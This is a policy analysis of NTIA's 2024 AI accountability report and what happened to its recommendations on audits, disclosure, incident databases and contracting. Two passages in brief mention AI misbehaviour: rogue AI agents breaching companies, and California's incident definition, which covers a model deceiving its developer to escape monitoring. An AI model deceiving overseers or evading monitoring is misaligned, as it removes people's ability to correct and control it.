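Such events, known as near misses, are also much more common than disasters. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed reporting systems in nine US industries. They cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. Nobody knows whether the proportions are similar for AI, but if they are, a database of only serious harms would leave out most of the evidence.

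Getting anyone to report is difficult. NTIA thought that filling the database "could require either incentives or mandates" for deployers. This seems right, since a retailer that reports its own near miss risks bad publicity and perhaps a lawsuit, while most of the benefit goes to other people. Existing databases get around the problem by relying on the press. One of the most prominent is the AI Incident Database, and by September 2023 its editors had drawn 547 incidents from 2,813 media reports. This approach misses incidents that don't make the news, such as a recruiter quietly correcting a list.

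NTIA also wanted individuals and communities to be able to report incidents easily and to act on other people's reports, which requires them to know that AI was involved. It said that people should know when an AI system that affects them is being used, and noted that New York City makes employers tell job applicants when they use AI. For fake images and video, it put some hope in watermarks and in digital signatures that show where a file came from. It acknowledged that people may strip out watermarks, that developers of open-source models may not include them, and that companies would have to agree on a standard.

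People also tend to complain to whoever sold them the product. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers who reported a product problem told the retailer or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and only 10% told a government agency. A federal website would therefore miss most complaints unless companies had to pass them on.

### The registries of deployments and audits

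NTIA also proposed two registries, which, like the database, it said "would be useful". One would list high-risk AI deployments across the country. Federal agencies had already begun publishing their own uses of AI, and a commenter suggested that a national registry could show non-technical readers how an organisation uses a system and what it has done to protect people's rights and safety. The other would list audits. The AI Policy and Governance Working Group had asked for a government registry of audit reports that the public could see on request. As alternatives, it suggested that auditors report to regulators, or that companies be required to respond to an auditor's recommendations within a set time.

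The registries would make incident reports more useful. After a report about the hiring tool, an official could look up which other employers use it and whether any auditor had tested it on applicants with career breaks, instead of having to ask the vendor.

Registries could help attackers. An audit report may describe exactly how to get past a system's safeguards, and a list of deployments shows where the system is used. NTIA said any registry would have to balance transparency against this danger, and its final recommendation covers only "disclosable" audits, a term it doesn't define. If companies decide what is disclosable, the registry will probably contain mostly good results. One solution would be to list every audit, with its date, scope and auditor, and withhold only the dangerous findings.

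### Two models that work differently

NTIA took its models for the incident database from medicine and aviation. It called the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) adverse-event database "exemplary" and described the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) as similar. Both collect reports about products already in use or operations already under way, so that experts can spot dangers that testing missed.

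Wei and Heim cite an estimate that device manufacturers, which are required to report, submit 90% of the reports in the FDA's central database. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), by contrast, relies on voluntary reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew, often about their own mistakes. NASA runs the system for the FAA and removes the names, and with some exceptions the FAA cannot use the reports to punish anyone. ASRS has received more than two million reports since 1975.

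The Aviation Safety Reporting System is an awkward model for NTIA because it gets its information largely by promising that reports won't have consequences, while NTIA's accountability chain depends on information having consequences. Wei and Heim found that reporting systems rarely both teach an industry about its failures and hold companies responsible for them, because people who expect a fine don't volunteer information. They suggest separate systems for the two purposes. NTIA didn't say which purpose its database was for, and most of the other design choices depend on that.

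The report warned of over-reporting if officials define the parameters carelessly or manage the platform badly. This is a serious risk for AI, since a popular chatbot could give so many wrong answers in a day that nobody could read all the reports about them. Including near misses increases the risk, because they occur up to 300 times as often as harmful events, according to an estimate cited by Wei and Heim.

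### The choices NTIA left open

NTIA did not define an incident, though it wanted near misses included. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), published by Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in the same month as NTIA's report, describes an AI incident as an event in which someone experiences harm directly linked to an AI system's behaviour. The recruiter's corrected list would not count under this description. A broader definition would include it, but companies exploit vague definitions. Some state laws used to exempt thefts of encrypted data from breach reporting, and companies did not report these thefts even when the thieves had also taken the key. Wei and Heim cite research which found that consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed the loophole.

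On who must report, Dixon and Frase want a hybrid system. Companies would have to report certain incidents, they could volunteer others, and members of the public could report harm themselves. Their most striking evidence comes from hospitals in New York. A mandatory state system recorded 11,028 adverse events between 1998 and 2003, while a national voluntary one received 176 from the state over a similar period. Some of that gap may come from definitions, because the voluntary system was for events that caused death, permanent harm or severe temporary harm. Still, a ratio of more than 60 to 1 is hard to explain without the mandate. The case for adding voluntary and public reports is that a mandate catches only what its drafters thought of. (Frase sits on the board of the organisation that oversees the AI Incident Database, so she has some stake in public reporting.)

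NTIA set no deadlines for reporting incidents. In cybersecurity, a 2022 law calls for operators of critical infrastructure to report substantial incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. Deadlines this short let the authorities respond while a response can still help, but a company may need weeks to work out why a complex model went wrong. Wei and Heim suggest that for severe incidents a company could send a brief first report and add the details and the cause later.

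Confidentiality is harder to settle. In one survey of healthcare providers, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if lawyers could not obtain the reports for use in court. But an injured patient may need those reports as evidence, and investigators can't question an anonymous reporter. Confidentiality also doesn't guarantee participation. The Federal Railroad Administration copied ASRS, with NASA again running the system, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be more willing to join, since the developers compete fiercely and already guard technical details. The FAA also runs some of its other voluntary programmes with trade unions, which barely exist in the AI industry. The case for requiring companies to report looks stronger than the case for copying ASRS, though a confidential channel might still suit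 their employees.

NTIA did not settle who would run the database, writing that existing agencies or new bodies could do the work. A regulator can act on what it learns, but may not welcome reports that make its oversight look poor. An agency with no power to punish, like NASA in aviation, wins trust more easily. Splitting the job among many agencies can produce duplicate reporting requirements, as it has in cybersecurity, where 22 federal agencies have imposed at least 45 requirements. Dixon and Frase therefore propose one federal standard for the minimum information in every report, which each agency could adapt to its field.

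They also want an independent board to investigate serious AI incidents, as the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) does for plane crashes. The NTSB cannot force anyone to adopt its recommendations, but it establishes causes. NTIA does not include such a board in its list of tasks for the federal government, so a serious incident could enter the database without anyone finding out why it happened.

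## How the report was received and what became of its recommendations

NTIA's press release made one recommendation sound stronger than it was in the report. In the release, NTIA (2024) said that federal agencies "should require independent audits and regulatory inspections" of high-risk AI, whereas Recommendation 6 of the report is that they "require as needed independent evaluations". The release left out "as needed", which gives agencies discretion, and replaced "evaluations" with the narrower "audits", although the report also counts red-teaming and performance tests as evaluations. A fact sheet that NTIA (2024) issued the same day repeated the release's wording but kept one limit from the report, that only "some models and systems" should be checked both before release and on an ongoing basis.

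Most of the press followed the announcement. Axios, MeriTalk, Nextgov and FedScoop all left out the fact sheet's limit, "as needed". Axios wrote that the government "should require" independent audits of high-risk systems. Readers of MeriTalk, which covers government technology, would have thought NTIA wanted continuing audits of every high-risk system. Bloomberg Law's headline, *Commerce Department Calls for Sweeping Audits of AI Models* (2024), made the plan sound larger still. Nextgov's *NTIA's latest policy recommendations look to improve AI accountability* (2024) and FedScoop's *NTIA calls for independent audits of AI systems in new accountability report* didn't make clear whether the audits would be compulsory.

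The reporters' omission of "as needed" was partly understandable, since Davidson told them that the government "ought to require" audits of the highest-risk systems, according to Roll Call. But he also said that a working audit system could take years to build. The law firm Wiley gave its clients a more careful account in *New Report from NTIA Calls for More AI Regulation*. Wiley also left out "as needed", but it quoted NTIA's doubt that audits of all high-risk systems were feasible yet and noted that the report had no immediate or direct effect on companies.

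### Objections and support

The sharpest criticism came from Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation. In *NTIA Calls for Independent Audits of AI Systems in New Accountability Report* (2024), a statement published by the center's parent body, ITIF, she argued that US businesses should hire more AI developers and engineers instead of diverting those resources to "auditors and lawyers". She wanted policymakers to rely on voluntary frameworks, which she considered more adaptable and effective when the technology changes fast. When FedScoop asked NTIA to respond, the agency referred the reporter to the press release and fact sheet.

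In the report, Goodman recommends that federal policy "not lean entirely on purely voluntary best practices" and that the government require some measures, "pegged to risk". She also calls law enforcement "an essential companion to self-regulation". So NTIA was not proposing to replace voluntary frameworks, and its requirements would not have applied to most AI products.

Omaar's point about resources is somewhat persuasive, because the people who can test an advanced model are often the people who could build one. But she didn't estimate how many engineers audits would divert, and NTIA didn't estimate how much new business the extra trust would bring. Her claim about adaptability is weaker because, although voluntary frameworks change quickly, companies can also use that freedom to do less, as AI21 Labs did when it stopped publishing its energy use.

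According to Communications Daily, Daniel Castro, a vice president at ITIF, said on the day of the release that US and foreign regulators were each proposing slightly different guardrails, and that only companies above a certain size could afford lawyers to deal with them all. NTIA partly agreed, and wanted federal agencies to harmonise their reporting requirements and align their inspections with those of regulators in friendly countries.

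OpenAI was more favourable. David Robinson, its head of policy planning, said at an NTIA event at Yale Law School that widely used foundation models needed a regulatory framework, as nuclear reactors and household appliances do, and that disclosure standards should come first. Chris Chambers Goodman, a law professor at Pepperdine, said that speeding up AI without guardrails, training and full knowledge of what a system can do was more "dangerous than innovative".

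Civil society groups welcomed the report with reservations. Serena Oduro of Data & Society told Nextgov that technical solutions would not produce accountability without social science, public involvement and regulatory action. With the invented hiring tool from earlier, for example, an auditor who compares shortlisting rates can find that the tool disadvantages women, but may have to talk to applicants to learn that career breaks are the reason. Oduro also hoped that NTIA would use its position in the Commerce Department to persuade companies that openness would benefit them in the long run.

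OpenMined, which develops open-source privacy software, called the report one of the most comprehensive US government frameworks for trustworthy AI. It said its comments had informed the passages on structured transparency. Its praise is unsurprising, since it makes tools for that purpose.

Ellen P. Goodman, the report's principal author, also had reservations. In an interview recorded a month after the release, Technology Policy Institute's *AI Accountability Policy with Ellen P. Goodman* (2024), she said it had been frustrating not to set standards, and that some commenters had probably wanted a ranking of risks as well. She also thought it unrealistic to expect a single auditor to certify everything from energy use to human rights.

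### A change of president

NTIA depended on others to carry out its advice, and the administration it was advising had less than ten months left. President Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025. The revocation did not address what agencies had already done under the order, according to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025). On 23 January, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which began a review of those actions.

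Some later measures resemble NTIA's recommendations, but that is poor evidence that NTIA caused them, because many others were proposing audits and incident databases at the time. Goodman said she couldn't claim "direct causation", although she saw many of the ideas "percolating in Congress".

### Audits: voluntary tests instead of requirements

The federal government has not adopted a general requirement for independent audits of high-risk AI in the private sector. Davidson had said that existing regulators, such as the Food and Drug Administration and the Federal Trade Commission, could build audits into their work without waiting for Congress. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a new agency that could audit AI companies and license those developing high-risk systems. The VET AI Act, which Senators John Hickenlooper and Shelley Moore Capito introduced in July 2024, was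 closer to recommendation 1, because it would have had NIST write voluntary guidelines for internal and third-party evaluations of AI. Congress passed neither proposal before its term ended in January 2025.

In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, a new body within NIST, access to major new models before and after release. The agreements provided for independent evaluation at both stages, as NTIA had recommended, but participation was voluntary.

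The Trump administration at first showed little interest in testing AI models before release, but moved towards it in 2026. In June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, asking developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models, the most advanced ones, before releasing them (Cameron, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, 2026). The order gives officials no power to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026).

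The administration finished the framework for these previews in August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) described it as a way to test models' hacking capabilities and noted that rogue AI agents had breached companies weeks before.

The tests partly do what NTIA wanted, since government evaluators examine a model before the public can use it. But they cover hacking, so they would not show that a hiring tool is biased or a medical one unsafe. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that, as of September, the White House had still not published the framework. NTIA had wanted evaluators to disclose their methods so that others could judge them, which outsiders cannot do while the framework is secret.

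Outside groups have tried to fill the gaps. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) called for independent assessment and published criteria for who counts as a trusted partner under the June order. A few days earlier, the federation, a science policy nonprofit, had proposed a clearinghouse to accredit AI evaluators and assign them to audits. This would prevent companies from choosing a lenient auditor, a problem that NTIA had recognised but left to professional standards and transparency.

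### Rules for the government's own AI

The government went further with AI that it uses itself. On 28 March 2024, the day after NTIA's report came out, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memo M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which required agencies to test and monitor any AI that could affect people's rights or safety. NTIA's report didn't prompt the memo, since it had already praised a draft, but Goodman saw the final version as consistent with her recommendation on contracting.

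In April 2025, OMB replaced its earlier memo with M-25-21, which covers "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety. The White House (2025) presented the change as a way to speed up adoption, and quoted an official who blamed the government's slow progress largely on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes".

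| | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | Agencies test in conditions as close as possible to real use, and don't use the AI if the tests fail to show that it brings the expected benefits and that the risks are under control. | Agencies test before deployment and prepare plans to reduce risks, based on expected real-world outcomes. |
| Independent review | An office in the agency that was not directly involved in development reviews the evidence. | A reviewer in the agency who was not involved in development comments on the impact assessment, and an official signs to accept the risk. |
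| Monitoring | People review the system at least once a year and after significant changes, with new real-world tests. | Agencies test and periodically review the system "where feasible", on a schedule they set. |
| Unacceptable risk | Agencies stop using the AI if they can't reduce the risk enough. | Agencies make "appropriate mitigations" and stop any use that doesn't comply with the minimum practices. |
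| Exceptions | Waivers, and extensions of up to a year. | Waivers, and an exemption for small, temporary pilots. |
| Deadline | 1 December 2024 | April 2026 |

Neither memo requires independent evaluation in NTIA's sense, because both allow the reviewer to work for the agency that deploys the system. A reviewer from another office is better than none, but may find it awkward to stop a project that the agency's leaders want.

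The biggest change is in monitoring. Suppose a federal agency used the hiring tool and began recruiting people with career breaks. M-24-10 would have required a new review and a new test if this significantly changed the conditions of use, and a review within a year regardless. Under M-25-21, the tool still counts as high-impact because OMB lists pre-employment screening among the uses it presumes are high-impact. Monitoring must still be designed to detect changes in the context of use, but the agency decides how often to monitor and can skip a test it considers infeasible.

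M-25-21 also changed the rule on unacceptable risk. Its minimum practices don't explicitly require an agency that has completed the paperwork to stop using a system it knows is dangerous. They rely on the official who accepted the risk to make that decision.

Brookings nevertheless emphasised continuity between the two administrations, which is fair on testing before use. But it wrongly described public disclosure of waivers as a new requirement, when M-24-10 already had publication requirements for them. The Federation of American Scientists found similar elements in both memos but thought the greater discretion in M-25-21 made consistent implementation harder. This seems the better judgement on monitoring, because two agencies could now use the same product and check it at very different intervals.

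M-24-10's testing and monitoring requirements were in force for about four months before OMB replaced them, too short a time to show whether the yearly reviews worked.

### Disclosure: taken up by states and buyers

The standard disclosures NTIA recommended have not become a general federal requirement, but in December 2025, OMB memo M-26-04 told agencies to obtain certain documents when they buy large language models, including model, system or data cards. NTIA had hoped that government purchasing would spread such documents through the market. OMB issued the memo for a different reason, to carry out President Trump's order against ideological bias in AI.

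California went further for the largest developers. Its law SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires them to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a transparency report when they release a new frontier model. The report must describe the model's intended uses and how much outside evaluators took part in assessing its risks. SB 53 doesn't require independent audits, so a developer can report that it used no outside evaluators. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, also requires large developers to publish how they manage severe risks, but like SB 53, it doesn't cover small vendors of hiring tools.

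State laws of this kind soon met federal opposition. An order Trump signed on 11 December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard that would override conflicting state ones. Less than two years after NTIA had recommended making some accountability measures compulsory, the order told the agency's head to write conditions under which states with "onerous" AI laws would lose some of their federal broadband funding.

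### Incident reporting: many proposals and no national database

A national incident database attracted more interest after March 2024 than almost anything else NTIA had suggested. In June 2024, *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto et al., 2024) proposed a voluntary reporting hub, at an estimated $10 million to $25 million a year, and filled in several details NTIA had left open. NIST would probably run the hub, because it knows the industry and has no power to punish companies. Reports would cover both actual harm and hazards that could plausibly lead to it, and people who reported could stay anonymous to everyone except the hub's staff.

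They also suggested rewarding companies that contributed reports with earlier or fuller access to other companies' reports, provided they let the hub share a redacted version of their own. This is a clever answer to the problem that a company bears the burden of reporting while its competitors benefit. It would work best for large developers with staff to study the data, and less well for a retailer that uses one AI product.

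Robusto's *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* describes two bills on the subject in the same Congress. The Secure AI Act, from Senators Mark Warner and Thom Tillis, would have created a public database of AI safety and security incidents. The AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act would have required only a report on establishing one, and a House committee approved it in September 2024. Neither bill became law before that Congress ended.

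Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 said the government should promote AI "incident response", which means preparing organisations to deal with failures and attacks. It called for NIST to help develop standards and response frameworks. This work is useful for helping an organisation handle its own emergencies, but it doesn't let others learn from them as an incident database does.

By the end of 2025, the idea of a federal database had supporters who disagreed about much else. According to Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025), they included the Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, and the Center for Data Innovation, which had strongly objected to NTIA's regulatory plans. Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society wanted companies to be required to report the most serious events, such as deaths and disruptions of critical infrastructure,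 and allowed to report near misses voluntarily.

Supporters pointed to a rise of almost 50% in AI incidents between April and October 2025 in a database maintained by the OECD, an intergovernmental policy organisation. But as Croxton and colleagues had noted, the OECD relies mainly on media reports, so some of the rise may reflect more journalists writing about AI, and this uncertainty is a reason to collect better data.

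Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Bloomberg Government that sweeping requirements would burden companies and produce information of little use. He preferred to focus on critical incidents involving specific capabilities. He also expected political resistance if reports could lead to lawsuits. Jeanmarie replied that taking part would reduce the risk of litigation, because a company could show that it had learned from earlier incidents and acted reasonably. This is plausible for a company that fixed the problem, but the same records would help a plaintiff suing a company that had read about the fault and done nothing.

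States set their own incident-reporting rules before there was a national system. Under SB 53, developers of frontier models must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must tell an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Members of the public can also report incidents, and the reports are exempt from the state's public records law. New York's RAISE Act sets a 72-hour deadline and is due to take effect in January 2027.

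California's definition includes one kind of near miss, in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. But both laws address severe dangers from the most advanced models, so they don't help a recruiter who catches a hiring tool's mistake.

NTIA's two proposed registries have made less progress. Both OMB memos require most agencies to publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses, a practice that began before NTIA's report. The government has not extended this requirement to high-risk systems in the private sector, and it has no national registry of AI audits.

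### Government capacity: kept, but with a narrower purpose

NTIA had asked Congress to fund the AI Safety Institute and wanted some part of the government to develop common requirements for AI across industries. In June 2025, after the change of president, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which makes voluntary testing agreements with companies and evaluates capabilities that could threaten national security, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The AI Action Plan gave the center more work a month later, including guidelines that agencies could use to evaluate AI for their own purposes.

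So the government kept some of the expertise that NTIA wanted it to build, but with a narrower scope. NTIA had been as concerned with discrimination, privacy and consumer deception as with weapons. It had also imagined a body that might review high-risk systems before release and collect regular proof of companies' claims afterwards, but the centre has no power to require either.

Coordination within the government has lasted better. At least 57 agencies had appointed chief AI officers by July 2024, according to Brookings, and OMB kept these posts and the council on which many of the officers sit. The council will end after five years unless OMB extends it. It deals with the government's own use of AI, so it does little for cross-industry oversight of private companies.

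### Contracting: partly carried out

NTIA's recommendation that the government require its suppliers, contractors and grantees to follow sound AI practices came closest to being carried out. Biden's OMB issued a memo on buying AI in 2024, and Trump's OMB replaced it in April 2025 with M-25-22, which applies to solicitations issued after 1 October 2025.

M-25-22 directs agencies to ensure robust testing, evaluation and monitoring of the AI they buy, according to Federal Budget IQ's *White House shifts AI policy direction*. In the companion memo on AI use, OMB only encourages agencies, "where practicable", to keep testing purchased AI in real-world conditions and to require monitoring after they award a contract. According to Brookings, M-25-22 also stops vendors from using unpublished government data to train their commercial products unless the agency expressly agrees.

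The memos also differ from NTIA's proposal in whom they bind. OMB instructs agencies, and a supplier has to follow those instructions only if the agency writes them into the contract. Brookings notes that binding contractors typically requires changes to the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's main purchasing rules, or to an agency's own rules. The memos on buying AI don't cover grantees, so a university or local government can use AI with federal grant money without adopting the assurance practices NTIA wanted.
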